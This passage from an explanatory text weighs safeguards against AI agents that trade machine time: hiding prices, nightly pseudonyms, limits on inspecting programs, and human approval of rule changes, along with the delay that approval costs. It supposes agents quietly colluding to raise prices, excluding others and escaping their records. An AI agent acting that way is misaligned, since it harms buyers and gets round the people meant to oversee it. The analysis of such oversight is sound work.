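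They could avoid this by hiding selling prices while leaving machine use visible. Other limits are harder to aim at collusion alone. Giving agents new pseudonyms every night would stop them from forming lasting cartels, but it would also let cheaters escape their records. And if agents are not allowed to inspect each other's programs, they lose the cooperation that Duclaux and colleagues found above a certain level of transparency.

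#### Requiring human approval

Human approval of rule changes addresses exclusion more directly, because it gives people a veto. It does little against quiet collusion, since two agents can raise their prices without changing any rule. How well it protects people also depends on who does the approving. Alder's and Brook's managers would profit from a price agreement and might approve it, so rules that affect buyers need the consent of someone who represents buyers.

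The main drawback is delay. If agents proposed 200 changes a night and a person spent three minutes on each, the review would take ten hours, and Alder's forecast would be useless long before the review ended. Letting agents change rules within approved limits would avoid most of this delay but would still put a careful company at a disadvantage. Hammond and colleagues expect agents that act without human involvement to outcompete those that wait for a person. If Alder requires approval and its rivals don't, customers may leave for the faster service, so the requirement would have to apply to Alder's rivals too.
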